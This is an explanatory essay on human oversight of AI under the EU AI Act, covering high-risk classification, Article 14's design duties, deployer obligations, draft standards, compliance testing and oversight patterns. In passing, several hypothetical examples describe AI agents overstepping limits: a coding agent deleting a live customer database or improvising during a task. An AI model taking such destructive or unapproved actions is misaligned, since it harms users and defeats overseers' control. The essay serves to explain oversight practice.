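# Human oversight of AI as a default practice beyond the EU's high-risk rules

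## Which AI systems EU law requires people to oversee

Human oversight of AI means that assigned people monitor an AI system and can intervene to reduce the risk of harm. For example, a bank employee might confirm or reject each loan refusal that a computer proposes, or an engineer might watch a fleet of delivery robots and be able to halt them. The European Union's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since 1 August 2024) requires such oversight for "high-risk" AI systems, which Article 14 obliges companies to build so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act contains no such duty for other AI systems, but many organisations have people approve, correct, stop or spot-check those systems too.

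Whether human oversight should be normal practice is a separate question from whether the law should require it. Both questions depend on which systems the EU AI Act classifies as high-risk, and that classification does not depend only on how much damage a system can do.

### Providers, deployers and overseers

The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. When a hotel licenses a booking assistant from a software company, the software company is the provider and the hotel is the deployer. An overseer is a person assigned to monitor an AI system and intervene in it, such as a receptionist whose job includes checking the assistant's bookings and cancelling wrong ones.

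After the system has gone a month without a mistake, the receptionist may start confirming bookings without reading them, including one that puts two families in the same room. This is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. The EU's legislators named it in Article 14.

### Two routes to high-risk status

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, apps that generate fake nude images of real people. The second level is high-risk systems, the third is systems that carry only transparency duties, and the fourth is systems of minimal or no risk.

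The first route to high-risk status, under Article 6(1), applies to AI covered by product safety law. The AI system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws in the Act's Annex I, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment for the product, in which an outside body checks that it meets the rules. Software that guides a surgical robot is a typical case.

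*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this route. A component now counts as a safety component only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that only shortens the wait for a lift is therefore not a safety component, provided a fault in it could not hurt anyone. The amendments also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope, and the Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. For the remaining products, the Commission can limit individual requirements, including Article 14, where product law already gives equal or better protection.

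The second route, under Article 6(2), runs through a list of uses in Annex III. The list covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Annex III lists particular uses within each of these areas, so a system is not high-risk just because it is used in one of them. The list includes software that scores the creditworthiness of individuals, for example, but not software that assesses only companies. The Commission can change the list only by a formal legal act.

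Along both routes, much turns on the "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

### Why adding a person does not remove the label

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, a provider cannot avoid high-risk status for a use in Annex III by promising that a person will make the final decision. Human review does not affect the classification because it cannot change the purpose for which the provider intends the system. One of the draft's examples is a tool that compares CVs with a job description and ranks the candidates. Recruiters can override the ranking, but the tool is still high-risk because they use its scores as a primary input when they draw up the shortlist.

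This reading seems right. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so if promising a human reviewer were enough to take a system out of that category, a provider could avoid Article 14 by announcing oversight. Nobody would have to ask whether the reviewer had the time, information or authority to do the job.

The European Commission acknowledges that the draft guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, says the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December.

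There is a real way out of the category, though only for Annex III systems. Article 6(3) exempts a system that does at least one of the following:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. It must not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
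- It prepares the ground for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions that a benefits officer will need.

In all these cases, the system does not materially influence the outcome. The European Commission wants them read narrowly. Software that files visa documents into fixed folders can qualify, but software that labels some documents "useful" and others "less useful" probably cannot. No system that profiles people can qualify. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone's reliability, performance at work or similar traits, so this rule excludes most tools that score individuals.

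Human involvement can help show that the system's own task is procedural or preparatory, but a provider cannot qualify for the exemption just by adding a reviewer.

An exempt system is not subject to any of the high-risk duties, including human oversight under Article 14. The provider makes the initial assessment itself, although it benefits from an exemption. As a safeguard, the Act requires the provider to document its reasoning before launch and register the system in an EU database. The EU simplified the registration duty in 2026 but kept it. National authorities can demand the documentation, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

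### One system inside the list and three outside

A CV-screening tool is high-risk even though it only reads and ranks documents, because hiring decisions affect people's livelihoods and employers know far more about the process than applicants do. Some other recruitment software falls outside the category. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the Commission's examples of systems that are exempt or not high-risk include a checker that flags potentially discriminatory words in job advertisements.

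An online shop's chatbot that reads complaints and grants or refuses refunds falls outside Annex III. The annex's entry on essential private services covers matters such as credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not shop refunds. A coding agent, which writes and runs software with little supervision, is also outside because software development is not a listed use. This holds even if the agent has access to a company's live customer database and could wipe it. An internal tool that summarises reports and meeting notes for staff is not a listed use either.

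Each of the three systems can become high-risk when its use changes. The chatbot would become high-risk if a public authority used it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The coding agent would probably become high-risk if its provider also offered it as a tool to rate the programmers who work with it. A provider cannot keep an agentic system out of the high-risk category by splitting it into harmless-looking parts, because the European Commission would assess linked components as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

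The summariser is the easiest of these systems to move onto the high-risk list by accident. It stays off the list only as long as its provider describes it, and its users employ it, as a summariser of ordinary business documents. If an employer's personnel department gives it a hundred job applications and asks for the best five, the employer has changed its intended purpose and can take on a provider's obligations under Article 25 of the Act. If the provider advertises it as fit for any task, the European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of its intended purpose. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not help if the marketing contradicted the exclusion.

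### When the duty begins

Article 14 does not yet apply. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I products, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The delay, which has drawn criticism, was partly due to a lack of technical standards showing providers how to comply. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one of the standards, on quality management, had been published by the time of the update.

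The same briefing gives 29 May 2026 as the date Parliament and Council adopted the amendments, which looks like a mistake. A footnote in the regulation records Parliament's position of 16 June and the Council's decision of 29 June, and the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) confirms the 29 June date. The presidents of the two institutions signed the text on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication.

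If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly, and the provider may keep selling units of the same model. A CV-ranking tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and never changes could therefore serve private employers for years without meeting Article 14. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

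### Legal duties outside the high-risk list

The refund chatbot, the coding agent and the summariser are still subject to law. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, the chatbot's provider must make sure that customers know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Article 4 requires providers and deployers of every kind of AI system to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy". The European Union softened this duty in 2026, and they do not have to guarantee any particular level of literacy. Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct. Consumer, product safety and anti-discrimination law apply as they would to any other business practice.

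The EU rule closest to a general requirement for human involvement is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the 2026 amendments to the AI Act left unchanged. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

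Article 22 of the GDPR applies whether or not a system is on the AI Act's list. It will seldom apply to the summariser or the coding agent, because they do not normally make decisions about individuals. The chatbot's refusal of a €15 refund for a broken mug would hardly count as significant, but its refusal of several thousand euros for a cancelled holiday might. Article 22 more clearly covers automatic rejection of job applicants, because the GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example.

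The Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21) made it harder for organisations to use the word "solely" to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off whatever the computer proposes. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman whose loan application had failed asked the agency how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA gave only general information and said that its business partners made the actual decisions about contracts. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, there would be a gap in applicants' protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency that understood it would not count as having made a decision.

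The two laws treat human involvement differently. Under the AI Act, a CV-ranking tool remains high-risk even if a recruiter can override its ranking. Article 22 does not apply when a person genuinely makes the decision, so organisations have a reason to involve someone even where the AI Act does not require it. After SCHUFA, they cannot count on avoiding Article 22 by having a person merely pass a score along. That judgment concerned credit scores, and the Court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score before the score counts as the decision. It is therefore unclear whether Article 22 covers an outside vendor's ranking that a recruiter follows nine times out of ten.

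## What Article 14 asks designers to build

A recruiter who accepts 90% of a computer's rankings may be checking each one carefully, or may have stopped reading them. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to build the system so that careful checking is possible. The European Commission's *Article 14* page incorporates the Digital Omnibus changes and still gives the article's five paragraphs in their original wording.

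A CV-screening system illustrates nearly all of them. Suppose a supermarket chain receives 400 applications for ten store manager jobs. It has licensed a tool that scores every CV from 0 to 100 and proposes the 40 highest scorers for interview. The software company is the provider, the supermarket chain is the deployer, and the recruiters who use the tool are the overseers.

### Purpose and proportion

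Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system, including suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Even a thorough audit before launch does not meet this requirement. The provider would also fail to meet it if the tool emailed the supermarket a shortlist of 40 names every Monday and kept the other 360 applications on the provider's server, because the recruiters would have nothing to compare the shortlist with.

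Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. In recruitment the obvious risk is discrimination, for instance if the tool marks down women who took several years off to raise children. Article 14 is meant to protect applicants, so it is not enough for a recruiter to check whether the shortlist will fill the vacancies quickly. The aim also covers risks from misuse that the provider can reasonably foresee. If busy managers are likely to treat any score below 50 as a rejection, even though the instructions forbid it, the provider has to plan for that, for example by leaving out any function for rejecting applicants in bulk.

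According to paragraph 2, oversight matters particularly where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality and accuracy. A provider that knows its tool penalises career breaks should therefore correct the tool, and leave recruiters to catch the errors it could not find or remove. The words "in particular" do not make this a strict order of priority, but it is hard to see how a provider could defend selling a tool with a known fault by arguing that a recruiter might catch it.

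Under paragraph 3, the measures depend on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A tool that proposes a shortlist needs less oversight than one that sends out rejection letters overnight. For the second tool, the provider might add a two-day delay before any letter goes out. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, adds in a non-binding guide to Article 14 that the less control a person can exercise over a system, the more demanding its testing and governance must be.

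The same paragraph divides the work between the two companies. The provider can build a measure into the system where that is technically feasible, identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, or both. A button that moves an applicant back onto the shortlist belongs in the software. Only the supermarket can arrange for a second recruiter to read some of the rejected CVs, but the provider still has to identify that measure before the tool goes on sale. A contract that makes the customer "responsible for human oversight" but names no measures would not meet this requirement.

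Article 14 is less clear on whether a provider may leave all the oversight measures to the deployer. The words "either one or both" seem to allow it, but the supermarket cannot add a missing button to someone else's software, and several of the abilities that paragraph 4 requires depend on what the software can do.

### Five abilities for the overseer

Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider must make these things possible but does not have to guarantee that the overseer does them.

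Point (a) covers understanding the system's capacities and limitations and monitoring its operation, so that the overseer can detect and deal with anomalies. For the CV tool, the provider could list known weaknesses, such as being less reliable on foreign qualifications and often misreading two-column CVs, and display the relevant ones beside each score. It could also add a drift alert, which warns recruiters when the tool doesn't behave as testing led them to expect. If a job portal changes its file format and the share of CVs that the tool cannot read jumps from 2% to 15%, the alert should reach recruiters that day.

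AESIA recommends plain-language information suited to each group of users. In its example of a system that proposes welfare payments, officials can see how often past predictions were right and whether similar families receive similar predictions. Recruiters could use the same comparison for applicants with similar careers. A banner saying that AI can make mistakes would not be enough, because it gives recruiters no idea where to look, and a single accuracy figure is little better.

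Point (b) requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially when the system supplies recommendations for human decisions. One suitable feature is to show the recruiter the score only after they have read the CV and entered yes, no or maybe. The recruiter can then see any disagreement and has to decide what to do about it.

AESIA also proposes a "forced error" mode, which deliberately generates some wrong outputs. The provider builds it, and the deployer runs it before launch and during staff training to study how people respond. In AESIA's example, a system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right dose. The CV tool could move an excellent candidate down to 310th place and record whether anyone retrieves the application. AESIA would limit the mode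 to test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real mistake.

A single slide about automation bias at an induction session is unlikely to keep anyone aware of it six months later. A screen with "accept" already ticked would work against point (b). Still, point (b) is weaker than it may look, because it concerns awareness of the bias, not its absence. A recruiter could understand automation bias and still follow every score, and the provider might have complied with the letter of point (b). A critic could make a stronger case from the word "effectively" in paragraph 1.

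To interpret the output correctly, as point (c) requires, the recruiter needs to know what the score means. A score of 80 might measure how closely a CV matches the job description, but a recruiter could misread it as an 80% chance of success in the job. The provider can explain the scale, list what raised or lowered each score, and offer counterfactuals, which show how the result would change if a fact were different. For example, the screen might show that an applicant who scored 58 would have scored 74 with two more years of managing staff. AESIA recommends counterfactuals, along with explanations that move from the general to the particular.

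A bare number in a red or green box would not satisfy point (c), and neither would a chart of statistical weights that only the provider's engineers can read. The clause mentions the "interpretation tools and methods available" only as an example of what to take into account, so it does not require providers to use any particular technique for explaining a model.

Point (d) gives the overseer the power to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. These are different acts, and the software has to support each of them:

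- The recruiter sets the tool aside for a whole vacancy, perhaps because the job is too unusual for it.
- The recruiter disregards one applicant's score and judges the CV alone.
- The recruiter overrides the proposed shortlist by adding someone the tool left out.
- The recruiter reverses a rejection that has already taken effect, reopening the application and telling the applicant.

An override button with a short reason field would cover much of this. AESIA wants the system to record what it proposed and what the person did, and the reasons make that record more useful to the provider. But if overriding takes a written explanation and accepting takes one click, the design encourages acceptance, so the provider might also ask for reasons for a sample of acceptances. A tool that lets recruiters reorder the 40 proposed candidates but hides the other 360 would fail point (d), and so would one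 that deletes low-scoring applications. Few recruiters would use an override that needs a director's signature each time.

Point (e) requires a way to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", so that it halts in a safe state. The provider of the CV tool has to work out what "safe state" means, because the phrase lacks the obvious physical meaning it has for a surgical robot. A sensible answer is that no unsent rejection goes out, every unfinished application returns to the queue with its documents intact, and the recruiters can carry on by hand. AESIA adds that the deployer should have a business continuity plan for restoring the process.

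A stop button does not bring the system to a safe state if it closes the recruiter's screen while the server keeps sending letters, or if it halts the tool halfway through a batch and nobody can tell which applicants it has already rejected. A procedure of emailing the provider's help desk and waiting until Monday would be no better for a tool that acts over the weekend.

### Two people for remote biometric identification

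Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for one kind of high-risk system, remote biometric identification. Such a system identifies people, usually at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other traits with a database. The CV tool doesn't do this, but a system that compared faces at a football stadium's gates with a list of banned fans would.

The stadium could not turn a fan away because of a biometric match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority had separately verified and confirmed it. If the second steward sees the first one's answer and clicks "agree", the two probably haven't verified the match separately. A provider could prevent this by hiding each steward's answer until both have responded.

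The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exemption therefore depends on a law to that effect, and an authority cannot skip the second check just because it finds it too slow. The exemption removes only the second person, and the first four paragraphs of Article 14 still apply. Even so, it is available where an error may do the most harm. A false match by the police, for example, can lead to an arrest.

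### The deployer's part

A provider can supply all these features, but the employer may still give nobody time to use them. Article 26(2) of the Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties in full.

In the supermarket, competence would include knowing what a store manager does and what counts as discrimination. Training would cover the tool itself, and AESIA advises deployers to assess what staff have learnt and to pay special attention to new versions of the system. Authority means that the recruiter can shortlist a low-scoring applicant without first having to persuade anyone. The Act does not define support, but it presumably includes enough time and a colleague to consult about hard cases. A trainee who must get through 400 applications by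 Friday, and whose manager complains about every override, lacks most of these.

Many companies seem to think they meet the duty by naming someone. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that in practice teams point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether a recruiter understands the scores or is allowed to depart from them.

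Other parts of Article 26 support the overseer's work. The supermarket must use the tool according to its instructions, monitor it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months in most cases. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them, so a rejected candidate knows there may be a score to ask about.

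Within these limits, Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities. The supermarket decides how many recruiters to assign and how to divide the applications among them.

### What the law leaves open

Article 14 sets no detection rate (the share of the system's errors that the overseer must notice and act on) and no minimum review time. If one recruiter has to handle all 400 applications in a seven-hour day, each gets 63 seconds. The only grounds in the text for objecting to this are general words such as "effectively" and "support".

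Article 14 also does not require a person to approve each decision. The supermarket could have recruiters confirm every rejection, which would put a human in the loop, meaning that no decision takes effect without a person's contribution. Or it could let the tool reject applicants by itself while recruiters watch for alerts and reverse mistakes, which would put a human on the loop. Article 14 does not rule out this second arrangement, although Article 22 of the GDPR may. Paragraph 4 includes the power to reverse an output, which would make little sense if every output had to wait for approval. When legislators wanted people to confirm individual results, as they did for remote biometric identification, they wrote that into paragraph 5.

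AESIA goes further than the Act. It usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, even when the volume of decisions is large, because harm to fundamental rights can be difficult to reverse. A wrongly rejected applicant, for example, may have lost the job for good by the time a recruiter notices the error. But AESIA also concedes that a person often cannot intervene in every action of a high-volume system. Its advice to prefer human approval is a reasonable default for hiring, but the text of Article 14 gives little support for requiring it of every high-risk system.

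Leaving so much open makes sense because the same article has to cover surgical robots, exam software and credit scoring. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's research service, the JRC, accepts that standards may be unable to prescribe oversight measures for every system. It calls instead for standards that set clear requirements for how providers choose, implement and test the measures, with verifiable outcomes.

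### The standards that are meant to fill the gap

A harmonised standard is a technical specification that the European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has assessed it and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) calls for a standard that covers every element of Article 14 and includes, where applicable, objectively verifiable criteria.

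prEN 18229-3 is the draft written in response to this request. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards institute's listing of the draft, includes a detailed table of contents. Several headings correspond closely to Article 14, with separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and on moving to a safe state. Others cover matters that the article leaves out: the "reaction timeframe", systems for which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and overload and conflict. The reaction timeframe is presumably the time within which a person has to act, which for the CV tool might run until the rejection letter goes out.

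The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. Advance approval of every decision is not a separate category, which fits the reading that Article 14 does not generally require it. By contrast, the section on remote biometric identification has one clause on technically preventing unreviewed identification results and another on keeping the reviewers independent.

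Two further headings in the draft standard could make it stricter than the text of the Act. One covers testing for automation bias as well as awareness of it, and the other limits the residual risk that a provider may leave to measures carried out by the deployer. Those limits would partly settle whether a provider can hand the whole task of oversight to its customers. However, the headings do not define what counts as passing, and a clause on testing could require a numerical threshold or only a written test plan.

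The draft is still some way from having legal effect. DIN published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, but no result of the enquiry appears to be public as of early December. The quality management standard, the first to support the AI Act, took more than eight months after its enquiry closed to take effect as a harmonised standard. That enquiry closed at the end of January 2026 with 1,288 comments and too few votes in favour, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The standard took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

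That is about eight and a half months. At the same speed, the oversight standard would take effect in late June 2027, about five months before Article 14 begins to apply to CV-screening tools. But the European Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend or replace it, as it did with an earlier request in 2025.

The draft oversight rules may be able to skip the formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that allows this for drafts that succeed at the enquiry stage. The standards bodies then deal with the comments in the next version. Skipping the vote saves months, but a sound objection to the rules might not affect the first edition, which providers would use when the duty begins.

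Outsiders have a limited view of this standards work. ETUC, the European Trade Union Confederation, notes that ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements, and DIN sells the oversight draft from €105.20. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the European Commission to make the work more transparent. Her request matters especially for Article 14, because the people who draft the standard will largely decide what "effectively" means in practice.

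AESIA's guide directs providers to a different draft, prEN 18229-1. In February 2026 that draft still covered logging, transparency and human oversight. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that by May human oversight had moved to Part 3 and the draft covered only logging. AESIA last revised the guide on 10 December 2025, before the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, and promised an update once the amendments had passed. Its advice on Article 14 is still usable because the article's wording did not change.

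An international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, is also in preparation. ISS's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), the Serbian standards institute's entry for it, describes guidance for all types of organisation and the whole life of an AI system. A 12-week ballot on the draft began on 24 November 2025, and DIN's *Information technology* (2025), the German project page, lists a draft from that month but no finished standard. The document offers only guidance, so it cannot give a provider the presumption of conformity, which the JRC brief rules out for documents without requirements. An organisation that wants to oversee a refund chatbot or a coding agent does not need that presumption and may still find the guidance useful.

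### Testing whether a design complies

Even a finished standard will need a way to distinguish good oversight from oversight that only looks good. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of possible methods, from checklists completed by an auditor to studies in which researchers observe overseers at work and measure whether they catch the system's errors.

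A checklist for the CV tool might cover whether the recruiters have had training, whether they have been told about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. It is cheap, and a small company can complete it without hiring a psychologist. But a supermarket could tick every box even if nobody there had overridden a score in two years. It is also unclear where the list should end, since it could go on to specify the recruiter's skills or the longest permissible shift.

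The provider could test oversight empirically by planting 20 errors among several hundred old applications and asking recruiters to work through them. It should count both the errors they catch and their false overrides, in which a recruiter rejects a correct output, because a recruiter who rejects every output would catch every error without distinguishing good outputs from bad ones. Suppose the recruiters catch 14 of the 20 errors. The detection rate is 70%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%, which is too wide to tell whether the oversight is mediocre or good. With 140 catches out of 200 planted errors, the interval narrows to between 63% and 76%. However, someone has to prepare those 200 errors and pay the recruiters for their time. Recruiters who know they are being tested may also read more carefully than they do in their normal work.

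Langer and colleagues raise further difficulties with empirical testing. Results from a supermarket, for example, may not apply to a hospital that uses the same tool. It is also unclear how often to repeat a test, such as after a software update or a change of staff. And some errors have no agreed definition. Misreading a diploma is clearly a mistake, but whether a ranking is unfair depends on which concept of fairness is used, and no system can satisfy all of them at once.

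They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and a company could justify after the fact whatever it had done. The vagueness could also deter small businesses from using AI at all if they cannot afford a compliance department.

One remedy they suggest is to start with a checklist and move to empirical testing if the results are not clear enough. But a checklist tends to give clear results even when oversight is poor, because it checks for things like the presence of a stop button. The system's own records would be a better trigger for testing. If the CV tool logs both its proposals and the recruiters' final decisions, as AESIA recommends, an auditor could easily see that a recruiter had accepted 4,000 scores in a row at ten seconds each. The tool might have been right every time, but that record would justify the expense of planting some errors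 to see whether the recruiter catches them.

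## Oversight patterns before, during and after a decision

An oversight pattern is a reusable design that sets when a person sees a system's work, what they see and what they can do about it. Article 14 does not prescribe one, so companies choose among a handful that recur in hiring software, refund chatbots, coding agents and medicine. The patterns differ most in what happens when the person does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) uses this difference to distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop.

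### Gates and switches

When a human is in the loop, the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. When a human is on the loop, the process produces decisions by default, but the person can prevent, change or override one, or alter the process itself. For example, if an online shop's chatbot proposes refunds and a clerk has to approve each one, the clerk is in the loop. If the chatbot pays refunds by itself and the clerk can cancel a payment before it leaves the bank, the clerk is on the loop. When the clerk is ill, the shop pays no refunds under the first arrangement and every refund, including fraudulent ones, under the second.

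On the influential scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, a computer at level 5 acts if a person approves, while a computer at level 6 gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. If the person does not respond, the action goes ahead only at level 6. Baum and Laux regard the move from level 5 to level 6 as a change in kind, not just in degree.

They divide on-the-loop involvement by its timing:

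- Synchronous involvement lets the person intervene before a particular output takes effect. It need not be quick. If the chatbot's refunds go to the bank at 6 p.m. whether or not the clerk has looked at them, the clerk has all afternoon to strike one off the list.
- Asynchronous involvement comes after outputs have taken effect. The clerk reads last week's refunds and changes how the chatbot will handle the next ones.
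- Anticipatory involvement comes before the system runs, for example when a manager caps refunds at €200. Baum and Laux distinguish this from ordinary design: the limit has to fit a particular deployment, and someone must be able to revise it after seeing how the system behaves.

This scheme has no obvious place for undoing a decision. Baum and Laux treat asynchronous correction as a way to shape only later decisions. But a clerk who discovers that the chatbot wrongly refused a refund three days ago can still pay it, and Article 14 expressly includes the power to reverse an output. Reversing the refusal does nearly as much good as a veto would have done, but reversal is impossible when an AI has deleted a database with no backup.

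Baum and Laux interpret human oversight under Article 14 as an on-the-loop role with extra conditions. The overseer must be systematically prepared to monitor the system consciously and intervene, and must be in a position to do so, to reduce the risks substantially. A clerk who approves every refund without reading it doesn't meet these conditions, despite being in the loop. Baum and Laux therefore think that a well-prepared human on the loop may protect people better than the formal human participation that the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require.

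The claim fits Article 14, which does not generally call for advance approval. It sounds odder for a clerk who reads every refund carefully before approving it, since most people would call that oversight. Baum and Laux can answer that the clerk is both a step in the process and a check on it. These roles can conflict, because a clerk with a deadline for clearing the queue has a reason not to find problems. Baum and Laux suggest having someone else review the overall pattern of decisions, or building software that shows the clerk where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

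### A sign-off, a veto window and an emergency brake

A mandatory sign-off counts as human-in-the-loop oversight even when it has become routine. If a rejection letter cannot go out until a recruiter clicks "confirm", the recruiter is in the loop, even on a day when they click 300 times without reading. "In the loop" describes only the recruiter's place in the process, so the term can't be used to judge how good the oversight is.

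A timed veto window may use the same screen as a sign-off, and even the same list of letters. It works as an off switch, because the recruiter has two days to cancel any letter before the rest go out. If the recruiter opens every case, the two patterns will produce much the same letters. If the recruiter is too busy to do so, unreviewed letters go out under a veto window but wait for approval under a sign-off.

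Utah legislators may soon give this difference legal consequences. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law on clinical AI that the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted on 24 November. Under the draft, "meaningful review" means that a licensed clinician evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them, and has the authority to change or reject it. Letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it does not count.

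Automatic emergency braking happens too fast for a person to approve or veto it. At 50 km/h a car travels about 14 metres in a second, so a driver who needs a second to react may already have hit a pedestrian. Baum and Laux do not consider this driver a meaningful live overseer of the brakes. But someone who can adjust the system's sensitivity or the distance at which it brakes exercises anticipatory control.

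A car might wait for the driver to confirm a lane change but choose its own route unless the driver overrules it. The driver is then in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for navigation. A company should therefore say which decisions have a human in the loop rather than apply the term to a whole product.

### Approving each action or a whole plan

Human oversight of coding agents depends heavily on how much each approval covers. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user to allow or refuse each command or file change before it goes ahead, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* explains that users of some of the company's other products can also set each type of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". Someone might let the agent read their calendar freely but require approval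 for every invitation it sends.

Requiring approval for each action works well for payments or emails to customers, where actions are few and easy to judge, and mistakes are hard to undo. On long tasks, people stop paying attention. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue and reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts, though that figure alone does not show how many they read.

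Even an attentive user can miss a problem that is spread over several actions. Suppose a shop asks a coding agent to move its customer records to a new database, which takes 60 commands. Command 43 deletes the old records. This is safe only if command 31 copied all of them, but the approval prompt for command 43 shows only the deletion, so the user would have to remember what happened 12 prompts earlier.

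With plan approval, the programmer sees perhaps six steps before anything happens and may notice that the plan deletes the old records before checking the copy. The programmer can fix this by swapping two lines of the plan. Claude Code offers this as Plan Mode, in which the user can edit the agent's plan, approve it as a whole and still intervene while the agent works. In Baum and Laux's terms, the user is in the loop for the plan and on the loop for the steps that follow. Anthropic says users tend to want to exercise their judgement on the overall strategy, which seems plausible, although Anthropic sells the product.

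Plan approval suits long tasks whose steps depend on one another, but the person approving a plan can't foresee everything the agent will do. "Remove obsolete files" may cover a file the programmer still needs, or the agent may hit an unexpected error partway through and improvise. Agents also hand parts of a task to subagents, which are copies of the model working in parallel, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the work harder to follow as a single thread. A programmer could address part of this by approving the plan once and requiring separate approval for each irreversible step. The agent should also seek new approval if it has to change the plan in any important way.

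### Bringing in a person for difficult cases

Escalation sends a minority of cases to a person, based on a rule or a confidence threshold. The refund chatbot might settle ordinary requests itself but send a clerk any request above €200 and any case in which its confidence falls below 90%. The clerk sees the customer's message, the order history and the chatbot's proposal, and makes the decision before any refund is issued. Requests that aren't escalated may get no human check.

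*RAIUC04-BP02 Identify human oversight opportunities*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, advises companies to place human review where the quality of inputs or outputs is harder to judge, and to look for points where errors could have significant consequences. It suggests giving reviewers explanations, confidence scores and similar past cases. The advice is sound but brief, and it does not address the main weakness of escalation, which is that a system can assign high confidence to a wrong output.

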